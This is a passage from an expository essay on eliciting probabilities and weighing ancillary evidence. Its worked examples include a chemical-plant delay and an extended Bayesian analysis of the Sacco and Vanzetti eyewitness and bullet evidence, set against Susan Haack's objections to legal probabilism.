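The sample shows how the method works but not whether it makes probabilities more accurate. The chapter on biases relies mostly on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who consulted for SRI. In *The ‘heuristics and biases’ bias in expert elicitation*, Kynn (2008) argues that people who study elicitation have treated this research as definitive even though later work has largely refuted many of its claims. Her criticism weakens the case for some of the corrections, such as moving an estimate towards an average because assessors supposedly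 neglect averages. It matters less for the clairvoyant test, since a vague question is a problem whatever biases people have.

### Forming a belief and then qualifying it

A psychological theory explains why so much of the interview should come before the numbers. In *Belief, knowledge, and uncertainty*, Smith, Benson and Curley (1991) distinguish reasoning from judgement: a person first reasons from data to a conclusion, then judges how strongly to believe it. They describe the reasoning using Toulmin's scheme of data, claims and warrants.

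The engineer at the plant, for instance, reasons from the failed test and the empty parts store to the belief that repairs will use up the spare time. The 0.95 is a judgement of how far to trust that belief. If the engineer has forgotten that the supplier can fly in a part overnight, the mistake is in the reasoning, and asking more carefully whether the number should be 0.95 or 0.9 will not correct it.

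Benson, Curley and Smith applied this account to professional practice in *Belief Assessment* (1995). They argued that methods for helping experts form beliefs were underdeveloped because researchers had traditionally treated subjective probabilities as products of judgement alone. They classified and evaluated analysts' existing procedures for this task. They found these procedures useful for communicating beliefs and guiding the construction of probabilities, but thought that experts needed better support for their reasoning.

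The SRI interview is a partial exception to this criticism, since its structuring and conditioning phases are mainly about forming beliefs. But most of its questions are meant to bring out information or correct a bias. The interviewer doesn't ask the expert to write down each step from the information to the conclusion, as Wigmore or Toulmin would, so both could finish the interview without noticing a gap in the argument.

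The two phases are also less separate in practice than in the theory. While trying to choose between 0.9 and 0.95, the engineer may think of an exception and go back to reasoning. Stael von Holstein and Matheson allow for this by telling interviewers to return to the earlier phases when an assessor's answers seem to rest on different assumptions.

Curley and other members of the same group tested whether people construct arguments when they assess probabilities. They recorded people thinking aloud and published an analysis of their arguments in 1995. People did construct arguments, both to form beliefs and to assess the probabilities of those beliefs, but they used only a limited amount of the relevant evidence. Most of their reasoning was causal, though they also argued from categories, resemblance and authority.

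All four kinds of argument could come up at the plant:

| Kind of argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal | The failed part takes weeks to replace, so the plant will be late |
| Category | This is a chemical plant, and chemical plants often open late |
| Resemblance | The site looks like another one that opened late |
| Authority | The project director says that the plant will open on time |

The preference for causal reasoning makes likelihoods harder to elicit. A failed test can cause a delay, so people tend to reason from the failure to the delay. To assess the likelihood P(E | H), they must reason in the other direction and judge how probable a failed test is at a plant that turns out to be late. An analyst may do better to ask for the causal judgement first and then use Bayes's rule to see what it implies about the likelihood. Howard's redundant maps suit this situation because they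 let people make the judgements they find natural.

### Testing whether maps evoke more information

In *Evoking Information in Probability Assessment* (1997), Browne, Curley and Benson wrote that decision analysts widely used influence diagrams and knowledge maps, but nobody had reported an empirical test of either. They ran an experiment in which people had to assess probabilities, and compared knowledge maps with a control condition and with a new method of their own. The new method used a set of directed questions based on their theory of how people reason when they assess a probability.

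Both methods drew out more and better information than the control. They also produced different kinds of information, so the researchers suggested using them together. This is sensible because someone drawing a map chooses what to add and may never think of a topic that a direct question would raise, while someone answering questions may leave out a relevant fact that no question covers.

The comparison looked at the information people produced, and more or better information doesn't guarantee a more accurate probability. The engineer who remembers the loose cable and the trial run still has to decide how much each should change f, and could easily overreact. But the result supports Benson, Curley and Smith's claim that the first phase can be improved. It also suggests that people who answer without help leave out things they know, which agrees with what Curley's group found when people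 thought aloud.

### Whether evocative information is ancillary evidence

Schum's comparison is right about how the two work. The crew's experience supports the 0.5 and the 0.95 on the engineer's map just as the technician's grudge supports h and f on a chart like Schum's. In both cases, someone who disagrees with a number can check whether the items beside it justify it.

But by definition, ancillary evidence must bear on the strength of a link in an argument, whether or not anyone notices, while evocative information must help somebody think, which many things can do. The next table applies both definitions to the technician's report.

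| Item | Evocative? | Ancillary? |
|---|---|---|
| The technician has a grudge, and the analyst knows it | Yes | Yes |
| The technician has a grudge that nobody has discovered | No | It would be if someone found out |
| A quarter of comparable plants open late | Yes | No, because it bears on the delay itself |
| The technician reminds the analyst of a character in a novel who lies | Yes | No |
| The analyst imagines the technician confusing two machines | Yes | No |
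| A checklist asks whether the technician watched the test | Yes | No |

The third item shows that evocative information can support the prior odds as well as the likelihoods. Schum notes that Howard's term also covers support for value judgements, such as how much the customer would mind a delay, a role that evidence about other evidence does not have. The last three items (the novel, the imagined mistake and the checklist) are not evidence about this technician, because they would be the same whether the technician was careful or careless.

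People find it hard to judge probabilities without using their imagination. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes an expert who has to judge how efficient a company would be if its staff had very little training, its managers were highly incompetent and its morale was very high. The expert can hardly name such a company, so has to imagine how one would perform. Judging the likelihoods of a singular event often requires imagination too.

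Imagination can therefore be useful without being evidence. Imagining a mistaken report helps the engineer remember the trial run, which is ancillary evidence, and the analyst can check when it took place. If the engineer imagines the technician confusing two machines but knows of no second machine, the engineer has only a question to investigate.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson partly obscure this difference when they write that "information" may be defined as anything that causes a person to change a probability. By that definition, an imagined story is information if it changes the assessor's probability. So is an irrelevant number that the interviewer mentions, although they warn that such a number can act as an anchor and pull the assessor's answers towards it. Something can change a person's mind without giving a good reason for the change, and Schum needs good reasons if ancillary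 evidence is to provide grounds for likelihoods.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that people judge an event probable if they can easily tell a convincing story that leads to it. People seem to give more weight to the coherence of the story than to the probability of the events in it. Their examples are market researchers who explain persuasively how sales could reach a high level, and lawyers who arrange the evidence in court into a smooth sequence.

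A story can become more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added event can only make it less probable. Suppose someone says the plant will still open on time because the supplier will send a part by air, a second crew will work at night, the inspector will come early, and the new test will succeed. If each event has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of only 41%. That is the most this story can contribute to the probability of opening on time, which might be higher because the plant could also open on time in some other way.

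The same bias can distort a likelihood. In the earlier example, learning that the technician had a grudge raised f from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered the probability of a delay from 58% to 42%. An analyst who only imagines a grudge in vivid detail might make the same change without having learned anything. If the analyst had overlooked the possibility of a grudge and now gives it a 20% chance, f should rise only to 0.14, lowering the probability of a delay to 54%. If the original 0.1 already allowed for grudges, f should not change.

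Stael von Holstein and Matheson propose constructing more stories, including an equally coherent one that ends in the opposite outcome. Someone who has imagined a resentful technician inventing a failure, for example, should also imagine a resentful technician gladly reporting a real one. This makes it harder to mistake the ease of telling a story for the probability of the event.

However, a person who uses this remedy and finds two equally good stories may settle on 50%, which Stael von Holstein and Matheson themselves describe as a natural anchor when there are two possible outcomes. They recommend the same exercise against that anchor, hoping the assessor will see a difference between the two stories. The exercise could thus move a probability towards 50% or away from it, and it has no rule for where to stop. A better check is to set a story out as a chain and judge each step, as Schum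 does with evidence, because this separates how well the steps fit together from how probable they are.

Evocative information can also be counted twice without anyone noticing. Suppose the analyst has already heard the technician's report when giving the prior probability of a delay, and so says 40% instead of 25%. Updating on the report's likelihood ratio of 4 then gives 73%, when the correct answer is 57%. The interviewer's question about what the assessor thought before the specific information arrived helps prevent this. Writing each item beside the number it supports also helps, because an item used for both the prior and the likelihood ratio is then easy to spot.

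A written record can also separate facts from imagination. An analyst could mark each item beside f as known about this technician, generally true of technicians, or imagined. Another person could then check the known items against records, compare the generalizations with their own experience, and ask what evidence there would be if the imagined items were true.

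## The Sacco and Vanzetti evidence as a worked case

On 15 April 1920, two men attacked the payroll guards Alessandro Berardelli and Frederick Parmenter in South Braintree, Massachusetts, as they carried more than $15,000 from one shoe factory to another. The attackers shot both guards, took the money and fled in a car with three other men. Both guards died within a day. On 5 May police arrested Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, who belonged to an anarchist movement. A jury heard 59 witnesses for the prosecution and 99 for the defence, and in July 1921 it convicted both men of first-degree murder. Six years of appeals failed, and the state electrocuted them on 23 August 1927. According to JURIST's *The Trial of Sacco and Vanzetti*, people argued for decades over whether the two were innocent victims of politics or murderers who had received a fair trial.

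### Sorting 395 items of evidence

Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane applied Wigmore's method and Bayes's rule to the case in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti Evidence* (1996). Schum reports that they considered 395 items of evidence. They took 226 from the trial, whose transcript runs to more than 2,200 pages, and 169 from material that came out later.

The prosecution had to prove three propositions beyond reasonable doubt:

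1. Berardelli was killed.
2. He was killed during a robbery of the payroll he was carrying.
3. It was Sacco, with Vanzetti's assistance, who intentionally shot him during the robbery.

The charge was felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had planned the killing. The defence contested only the third proposition, for which the prosecution offered three lines of argument. Eyewitnesses placed the men at or near the crime, firearms evidence connected Sacco's pistol to a bullet from Berardelli's body, and the men's behaviour at their arrest and trial supposedly showed that they knew they were guilty.

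Kadane and Schum judged 164 of the items to be directly relevant to one of the three propositions. They first built chains of reasoning from these items, then looked for the links that the other 231 items, the ancillary evidence, had some bearing on. The finished network had 28 sectors, each covering one issue or line of argument.

Neither side at the trial had to set out its reasoning in such detail, so Kadane and Schum constructed the arguments themselves, from the prosecutors' standpoint. But the prosecutors in 1921 did not have the 169 items that emerged later. An analysis of all 395 items addresses whether the men committed the crime. Whether the jury had enough evidence to convict them depends on the 226 items from the trial, so the two questions could have different answers.

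The third proposition also joins two men in one claim. If Sacco shot Berardelli with help from someone other than Vanzetti, the proposition is false even though Sacco is guilty. JURIST notes that hardly anyone considered that only one of the men might be guilty until a 1961 ballistics test strengthened the case against Sacco. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously needs a separate hypothesis for each man. For the eyewitnesses who testified about Sacco, Schum shortens the hypothesis to "Sacco shot Berardelli", which avoids the problem in that sector.

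### Pelser and the workbench

The sector on what Sacco was doing at the time of the crime contains directly relevant testimony from seven witnesses. Lewis Pelser, one of the prosecution's two "star" witnesses, worked on the second floor of the Rice & Hutchins shoe factory, which overlooked the scene. He said he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw a man he identified at trial as Sacco.

Let H be the hypothesis that Sacco shot Berardelli, E the event that Sacco was at the scene, and E* Pelser's testimony. If Sacco shot Berardelli he must have been there, so P(E | H) is 1. The formula for a single source then reduces to

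L = h / [r(h − f) + f]

where h and f are Pelser's hit and false-positive rates and r is P(E | not H), the probability that Sacco was at the scene even though he did not shoot Berardelli. He could have been a passer-by, for instance, or one of the other robbers. Suppose r is 0.02, h is 0.8 and f is 0.1. Pelser's testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 7.0. (These inputs and the ones that follow are illustrative, not Kadane and Schum's.)

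Constantino, a defence witness who worked in the same factory, testified that several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench when the shots came. By itself, this testimony has no bearing on who fired. Workers would dive for cover whether the gunman was Sacco or a stranger, so the testimony is equally probable under H and its denial, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

But if Pelser stayed under the workbench throughout, he could not have seen the street, and he was no more likely to identify Sacco if Sacco was there than if he was not. His hit rate falls to his false-positive rate of 0.1, and the ratio for his testimony falls from 7.0 to 1. A juror who accepted Constantino's account would learn nothing about Sacco from it, but would have to disregard one of the prosecution's main witnesses.

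According to *Arguments in the Sacco and Vanzetti case*, a summary based on Kadane and Schum's book, Constantino admitted under cross-examination to doubts about what he had seen. Another witness, Brenner, said that Pelser had not been near the window, but then wavered too. On their own, these doubts would restore some of Pelser's credibility. But Pelser himself admitted under cross-examination that he had been under the bench, so it hardly mattered how reliable Constantino and Brenner were. Ancillary evidence can be redundant in the same way as direct evidence.

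Even with the admission, Pelser could have looked out before he took cover or after he came up. If a juror is 80% sure that Pelser saw nothing, Pelser's average hit rate is 0.24 and his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. To judge that probability better, the juror would need to know how long the shooting lasted and how long Pelser stayed down.

### Wade and the man who looked like Sacco

The other star witness, Lewis Wade, was in the street about 150 feet from the shooting. He would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. His testimony (F*) is therefore evidence only that someone who looked like Sacco was at the scene (F). A juror still has to infer that the man was Sacco.

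The force of Wade's testimony depends on what the juror already believes because of Pelser's. With h and f now standing for Wade's hit and false-positive rates, Kadane and Schum's ratio for Wade, given Pelser, is

L(F* | E*) = {P(E | E*, H)[P(F | E) − P(F | not E)](h − f) + P(F | not E)(h − f) + f} / {P(E | E*, not H)[P(F | E) − P(F | not E)](h − f) + P(F | not E)(h − f) + f}

Two of these probabilities are 1. If Sacco was the gunman he was there, so P(E | E*, H) is 1. If Sacco was there, then so was someone who looked like him, because nobody suspected the robbers of wearing disguises, so P(F | E) is 1 as well. Write p for P(E | E*, not H), the probability that Sacco was there though he did not shoot Berardelli, given Pelser's testimony. Write q for P(F | not E), the probability that a lookalike was there if Sacco was not. The formula shrinks to

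L(F* | E*) = h / {[p + (1 − p)q](h − f) + f}

The expression in square brackets is the probability that somebody who looked like Sacco was at the scene even though Sacco did not shoot Berardelli. The man could have been Sacco, with probability p, or, if Sacco was not there, a lookalike.

Suppose Wade's h is 0.8, his f is 0.1, and the chance of a lookalike is 0.2. If p is 0.05, the square bracket is 0.24 and Wade's ratio is 0.8/0.268, or about 3.0. If p is 0.9, the bracket is 0.92 and the ratio is 0.8/0.744, or about 1.1. Wade's words and accuracy are the same in both cases, but in the second, a juror who has heard Pelser already believes that Sacco was there, so a report of someone resembling him adds almost nothing.

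The value of p depends on Pelser's accuracy and on r. The next table keeps r at 0.02 and varies how many times more likely Pelser was to identify Sacco if Sacco was there than if he was not.

| Pelser's hit rate divided by his false-positive rate | p | Pelser's ratio | Wade's ratio after Pelser | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (he saw nothing) | 0.02 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.6 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
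| 50 | 0.51 | 25 | 1.5 | 39 |
| 440 | 0.9 | 45 | 1.1 | 48 |
| No false positives | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The last column can never exceed 50, because testimony about Sacco's presence can't have more force than his presence itself (1/0.02). Someone who ignored the redundancy in the fourth row would multiply Pelser's 45 by Wade's full 3.2 and wrongly get more than 140.

Discrediting Pelser moves the defence from the third row of the table to the first, which cuts the joint force of the two witnesses from 39 to 3.2. But Wade's own ratio doubles, because his testimony no longer repeats credible evidence. A defence lawyer who has discredited Pelser therefore has more reason to challenge Wade.

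p can be high even for someone who has only moderate trust in Pelser. Suppose someone thinks it quite possible that Sacco took part in the robbery while another man shot Berardelli, and so sets r at 0.5. If they judge Pelser only nine times as likely to identify Sacco correctly as falsely, p rises to 0.9. Wade's ratio is again 1.1, but Pelser's is only 1.8, and the two together come to 1.9. Both witnesses' testimony is weak here because Sacco's presence is itself weak evidence that he fired the fatal shots.

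The lookalike probability q needs just as much care, because no one has counted how often a man resembling Sacco was in that street. The value of q also depends on how loosely Wade meant "looked like" and on who committed the robbery if Sacco did not. In 1927 the law professor Felix Frankfurter argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* that members of the Morelli gang and Celestino Madeiros were responsible. If one of those men closely resembled Sacco, then on Frankfurter's theory q would be near 1 and Wade's testimony would be nearly worthless.

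The formula also uses the same q before and after Pelser's testimony, which assumes that his mistakes had nothing to do with lookalikes. That is hard to accept for these two witnesses, because a lookalike is one of the best explanations of a mistaken identification. Suppose Pelser had a 50% chance of naming Sacco if a lookalike was there and a 5% chance if neither man was. His overall false-positive rate would be 0.14, and if he did name Sacco by mistake, the probability of a lookalike would rise from 20% to 71%. With Pelser's hit rate at 0.8 and r at 0.02, Wade's ratio would be about 1.3, whereas the formula would give 2.7. The two witnesses are thus redundant partly because both could have made the same mistake about the same man. Adding an arrow to the network from the lookalike to Pelser's testimony would account for this.

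### Different stories from the same witnesses

The other five witnesses testified for the defence. Albert Frantello had passed two men leaning on a pipe-rail fence outside the factory five minutes before the crime, and said neither was Sacco. Several people testified that the two men at the fence were the attackers. The other four defence witnesses were just across the street during the shooting, and all said the gunman was not Sacco.

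There was ancillary evidence on both sides of Frantello's testimony. He said that the man he heard at the fence spoke "American", whereas Sacco spoke broken English at the trial. The prosecution then asked Frantello to look at some of the jurors and describe them, and he got their characteristics wrong. This directly tested his observational sensitivity, but only by sight, and his claim about the man's accent depended on hearing.

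Suppose that a guilty Sacco had a 90% chance of being one of the men at the fence and an innocent Sacco a 1% chance. Suppose also that Frantello would say "not Sacco" 90% of the time if Sacco was absent and 30% of the time if he was present. His testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40, which favours the defence by 2.5 to 1. If we raise the 30% to 60% because of the failed test with the jurors, the ratio becomes 0.70, which favours the defence by only about 1.4 to 1.

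Frantello's evidence also illustrates a difficulty that Di Bello (2026), in *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence*, raises for Bayesian networks of whole cases, among which he lists Kadane and Schum's. He distinguishes inferences about what happened from inferences about who did it. Frantello's evidence helps the defence only if the men at the fence attacked the guards, which is a claim about the event, and Sacco was not one of them, which is a claim about identity. Di Bello argues that a network of true-or-false propositions is not a rich enough language to represent how such inferences combine and reinforce one another. An analyst can still combine them by hand for one witness, as in the 90% above, but would have to do so again for every witness who described an attacker.

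Kadane and Schum derived a likelihood ratio for each of the seven witnesses, then filled in the ingredients with several sets of probabilities, each corresponding to beliefs a person might hold about the witnesses. They did not try to find one correct set. Schum calls the results stories, with the calculation supplying the ending. The probabilities were judgements someone could make after reading the ancillary evidence, and Kadane and Schum varied them to find out which disagreements changed the result.

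A small version of the exercise needs only two disagreements, over whether Pelser saw anything and whether the four witnesses across the street made their errors independently. If each of the four had a 30% chance of saying "not Sacco" when Sacco was the gunman and a 90% chance when he was not, each testimony alone has a ratio of 1/3. The four have a combined ratio of 1/81 if they are independent, but they are worth no more than one witness if they all shared the same bad view or had talked one another into the same opinion. The table combines these ratios with the earlier ones for Pelser and Wade, leaves out Frantello, and treats the defence testimony as conditionally independent of the prosecution's.

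| | The four count as one witness | The four are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pelser had a good view (third row of the earlier table) | 13 | 0.48 |
| Pelser saw nothing | 1.1 | 0.04 |

The same six testimonies can favour guilt by 13 to 1 or innocence by about 25 to 1. Agreeing on whether the four defence witnesses were independent would narrow this gap by a factor of 27, while agreeing about Pelser would narrow it by a factor of 12. Evidence about whether the four had spoken to one another would therefore be more useful than another witness to the workbench. Even the 13 to 1 ratio would raise a 1% prior probability of guilt to only about 12%.

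### Bullet III

Some of the stories were too complicated for equations, so Kadane and Schum analyzed them with a Bayesian network program called ERGO. One network dealt with the bullet that killed Berardelli.

Dr Magrath, who performed the autopsy, testified that he removed four bullets from the body and scratched a Roman numeral on the base of each. He said the one marked III caused the death. At the trial the prosecution showed a .32-calibre bullet with a III on its base, Exhibit 18, and a .32 Colt automatic, Exhibit 28, which it said Sacco was carrying when police arrested him. Both sides test-fired bullets through the Colt, and the prosecution claimed that the marks on them matched those on Exhibit 18.

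Two events in the network matter most. M is the event that Exhibit 18 was fired through Exhibit 28. B is the event that Sacco fired Exhibit 28 during the crime. Three other events support B: that Sacco fired a weapon at the scene, that he owned Exhibit 28, and that Exhibit 28 was the pistol police took from him.

Neither event alone shows that Sacco killed Berardelli. If the fatal bullet came from Sacco's Colt, someone else might have been using the Colt. If Sacco fired the Colt, he might have hit only Parmenter, or nobody. If both events occurred, Sacco was firing the pistol that killed Berardelli, which is why Schum calls the events synergistic. The following probabilities are invented to show the effect.

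| Event | Probability if Sacco shot Berardelli | Probability if he did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: the bullet went through the Colt | 0.73 | 0.05 | 15 |
| B: Sacco fired the Colt during the crime | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.0005 | 1,440 |

Multiplying the separate ratios would give about 234, a sixth of the correct figure, because M has a ratio of 15 on its own but 90 once B is known. Conditional dependence strengthens the evidence here, whereas it weakened the evidence from Pelser and Wade. Assuming independence throughout the case would therefore overstate the eyewitness evidence and understate the firearms evidence.

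These ratios are for the events, but the jury had only testimony about them. Part of the evidence for B came from Pelser, who also said he saw Sacco fire. If he was under the workbench, that testimony fails along with his identification, so Constantino's evidence weakens a link in the bullet network as well as in the eyewitness sector. An analyst who treated the sectors separately could discount Pelser in one and forget to discount him in the other.

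The authenticity of the bullet is a more serious problem. In *Postmortem* (1985), William Young and David Kaiser argued that the bullet shown to the jury was not the one from Berardelli's body. According to an article on the History News Network, they charged that the prosecution introduced a false bullet III and a false spent shell. The article also quotes the forensic scientist James Starrs, who replied that the book was "crippled" by its failure to take full account of a committee's 1983 re-examination of the firearms evidence.

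Someone who substituted a bullet to incriminate Sacco would have fired it through his Colt, so M would then be true whether or not he was guilty. If there is a 10% chance that this happened under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio for M drops from 15 to 5.2, or from 90 to 8.3 if B is also known. A modest suspicion about who handled the bullet therefore removes most of the synergy without weakening the evidence that the bullet and the pistol match.

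A better comparison of the bullet with the pistol cannot show whether the bullet was substituted, because a planted bullet would match too. On these numbers, ancillary evidence about the scratched numeral, or about who had access to the exhibits before the trial, would help much more than another ballistics expert who agreed about the match.

### Haack's objections

The philosopher Susan Haack has used the case to argue that probability is the wrong tool for legal proof. In *The Embedded Epistemologist* (Haack, 2012), she compared her own analysis of the evidence with probabilistic ones and found the probabilistic ones worse. She seems to have coined the term "legal probabilism" for the approach she opposes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as still a minority view among legal scholars.

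Haack holds that a standard of proof refers to how well the evidence warrants a conclusion. In *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law* (Haack, 2013), she classes Kadane and Schum with the subjective Bayesians, who treat degrees of proof as probabilities and probabilities as degrees of belief. She points out that American judges tell jurors to base their conviction on the evidence presented at trial, so a strong belief does not count as proof unless the evidence supports it.

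In her theory, warrant has three dimensions. The first is how well the evidence supports the conclusion, that is, how well the two fit together in an explanation. The second is how secure the reasons are, independently of the conclusion. The third is how much of the relevant evidence is included. She compares this to a crossword, where confidence in an entry depends on how well it fits the clue and the crossing entries, how sound those entries are, and how much of the puzzle is complete. Since a body of evidence can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, she concludes that degrees of warrant need not form a single scale and so cannot be probabilities.

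She also argues that warrant doesn't follow two rules of probability. The probabilities of guilt and innocence must add up to 1, but with hardly any evidence, neither conclusion is warranted. The probability that two independent claims are both true is lower than the probability of either (unless both are certain), whereas two pieces of evidence can together warrant a conclusion better than either does alone.

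Wright (2018), in *Haack on Legal Proof*, reports Haack's finding that neither of the two Bayesian case studies she examined, one of them Kadane and Schum's book, delivered what it promised, and that each applied "bewildering" mathematics to varying assumed degrees of belief. Wright thinks Haack's own method gave a more comprehensible and plausible analysis.

The argument about combined evidence is the easiest to answer. It rests on a confusion between the probability that two claims are both true and the effect of two pieces of evidence on a third claim. In the second row of the table for Pelser and Wade, adding Wade's testimony to Pelser's lowers the probability of the evidence from 0.8 to 0.64 if Sacco was the gunman, but from 0.32 to 0.086 if he was not. Because the second drop is proportionally much larger, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.5 to 7.5, and the combined evidence supports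 the hypothesis more strongly than either piece alone, as Haack says it should.

Another version of this problem does affect trials. Wright notes that jurors apply the standard of proof to each element of a claim separately, and that two independent elements, each 60% likely, are only 36% likely to be true together. Here the defence conceded two of the three propositions, so multiplying the three probabilities makes little difference. But the third proposition itself combines two claims. If Sacco is 80% likely to have shot Berardelli, and Vanzetti is 50% likely to have helped him if he did, the joint claim is only 40% likely. That figure seems to describe the evidence correctly and to be a reason to reach a separate verdict on each man.

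Haack's point about missing evidence is stronger. The ratio of 1.1 in the table of stories comes from one set of witnesses whose testimony nearly cancels out. A case with no witnesses would have a ratio of 1, which is almost the same, though the situations are different. Kadane and Schum's charts show the difference, since a reader can count the items of evidence and see which links have no support. The final ratio alone does not, so anyone who reports it should also report how much evidence it is based on.

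Her complaint about assumed degrees of belief is partly about the purpose of the exercise. Kadane and Schum varied their assumptions deliberately, to show how the conclusion depends on them. A reader who wants to know whether Sacco was guilty may reasonably find a collection of stories frustrating, particularly if nothing indicates which one to believe. The ancillary evidence is supposed to help the reader choose. It helps with Pelser, whose admission rules out the stories in which he had an uninterrupted view, but it is much less useful for judging the probability of a lookalike.

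The two approaches do not compete at every point. Someone can use likelihood ratios without claiming that "beyond reasonable doubt" means a probability of 95%. In Haack's terms, Constantino's testimony makes the prosecution's reliance on Pelser less secure, which agrees with the Bayesian analysis. But her theory gives no rule for how much Wade's testimony adds once Pelser's has been counted, or for when two facts about a pistol are stronger evidence together than their separate weights would suggest. People easily get these questions wrong without a calculation. Her emphasis on explanation helps earlier, when someone has to notice that a lookalike would explain both Pelser's mistake and Wade's honest report.

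### What an unsolved case can test

The case shows well how ancillary evidence works because the transcript preserves so much of it. A reader can trace how Constantino's testimony about the workbench affects Pelser's hit rate, and how the hit rate affects the ratio for his identification, and can check each step. If two readers disagree about Pelser, they can look up what he admitted. Without that record, they could only compare impressions of whether he seemed believable.

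The case is much less useful for checking whether likelihoods based on ancillary evidence are accurate. Nobody knows for certain who shot Berardelli, so we can't score anyone's probabilities against the outcome. The 1961 test and the 1983 examination added evidence but didn't settle the question, and both came more than thirty years after the executions. Even a conclusive answer would help only a little. If Sacco was guilty, an analyst who put the probability of his guilt at 60% and one who put it at 95% both correctly judged guilt more likely than not, and we can't tell from one case which of them was better calibrated.

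Kadane and Schum also decided which items were relevant, where each belonged and which dependences to include. Other analysts might have connected Pelser's mistake to a lookalike, or divided the third proposition between the two men, and obtained different ratios from the same 395 items. To test whether such charts improve judgement, researchers would have to give the same evidence to people with and without the charts, preferably in cases where the truth is known.

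## Turning reasons into a number

An engineer at the plant tells the analyst that the technician stood beside the equipment throughout the test but has a grudge against the contractor. The first fact makes an honest mistake less probable, and the second makes an invented failure more probable. Earlier calculations assigned a false-positive rate, f, of 0.3 to a technician with a grudge, but these two facts give no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4.

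### From a grudge to a false-positive rate

After interviewing the engineer, the analyst has to ask for f in a form the engineer can answer. Since f is the probability that the technician reports a failure when the equipment passed, the engineer must suppose that it passed and that the technician hasn't reported yet. This is hard for anyone who has already heard the report, so the best assessor is someone who knows the technician but hasn't heard it.

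Stael von Holstein and Matheson recommend a probability wheel, a disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, blue and orange, whose sizes the interviewer can change. The analyst asks the engineer to choose between two imaginary bets, one that pays $100 if the technician reports a failure and one that pays $100 if the wheel stops with the pointer on orange. Both bets are cancelled if the equipment really failed. The engineer prefers to bet on the technician when the wheel is 10% orange, and on the wheel when it is 60% orange. The analyst adjusts the sectors until the engineer has no preference. If that happens at 30% orange, then f, the engineer's probability that the technician reports a failure when the equipment hasn't failed, is 0.3.

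The engineer never has to name a number. This helps because experts dislike writing down subjective probabilities, which suggest an accuracy the experts feel they can't provide, according to *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001).

People can't easily tell thin sectors apart, so the wheel works best for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For smaller probabilities, the assessor can compare the event with a rare event of known probability. Ten heads in a row with a fair coin has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thirteen in a row about 1 in 8,000. An engineer who thinks a false alarm from the plant's automatic log is about as likely as thirteen heads has given an f of roughly 0.0001. Stael von Holstein and Matheson also suggest poker hands, but the probability they give for a royal flush, about 1 in 65,000, is that of any straight flush and is ten times too high. For a source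 as reliable as the log, a tenfold error in f can change the likelihood ratio nearly tenfold.

The analyst could also ask directly for the ratio h/f, which is how many times as probable a failure report is if the equipment failed as it is if the equipment passed. This one answer would be enough, because the report's force depends on h and f only through their ratio. However, people may be worse at judging ratios than probabilities. Wright and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which 36 students forecast events such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months, and 29 of them were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Odds on an event are not the same as a ratio of two likelihoods, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests asking for h and f as probabilities and using the direct ratio as a check.

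Suppose the engineer gives 0.9 for h and 0.3 for f, which implies a ratio of three, but also says a report is five times as probable after a real failure. The probability of a delay is 42% with a ratio of three and 50% with a ratio of five, so the engineer should think again about which answer is wrong.

Other checks use pairs of bets. The engineer who was indifferent between betting on a failure report and betting on 30% orange should also be indifferent between betting on no such report and betting on 70% blue. For a quantity such as repair time, the analyst can ask for a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and then for the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally probable parts. Suppose the engineer gives a median of four weeks and quartiles of three and six. A bet that the repair will take between three and six weeks should then be as attractive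 to the engineer as a bet that it won't. If the engineer prefers to bet that it won't, the quartiles are too close together.

The engineer can also check a value of f by working out what it implies. If the technician's f would be 0.1 without the grudge, raising it to 0.3 implies that the grudge would cause a false report on 2/9 of the occasions when the technician would otherwise have reported no failure, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The engineer can compare this with what the technician has done before. Someone who has complained for years but never falsified a result probably wouldn't lie that often.

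None of these checks removes the effect of how the analyst asks the questions. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), Anthony O'Hagan describes asking people on his courses how probable it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and how probable it was that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the larger figure first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. An analyst should therefore approach the point of indifference on the wheel from both directions.

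The number of possibilities on a list also affects the probabilities people assign. O'Hagan cites a 1978 experiment in which people assigned probabilities to the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories, while the other saw only the first three and "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities. This is a problem for a method that encourages people to write down objections. An engineer who sees grudges, trial runs and loose cables listed separately may give a higher f than one who sees "the technician is wrong for some reason". The longer list may have reminded the engineer of real risks, or the engineer may just have spread probability across the listed reasons.

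### The objection that the precision is spurious

Even if the engineer passes every check, a critic can object that the value of f has no adequate basis. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasons such as a grudge support an ordering at most. They show that f is higher than it would be without the grudge.
2. Anyone who gives a point value, such as 0.3, asserts more than those reasons support.
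3. Multiplying such values compounds the excess.
4. Therefore the final probability has a precision that nothing the analyst knows can justify.

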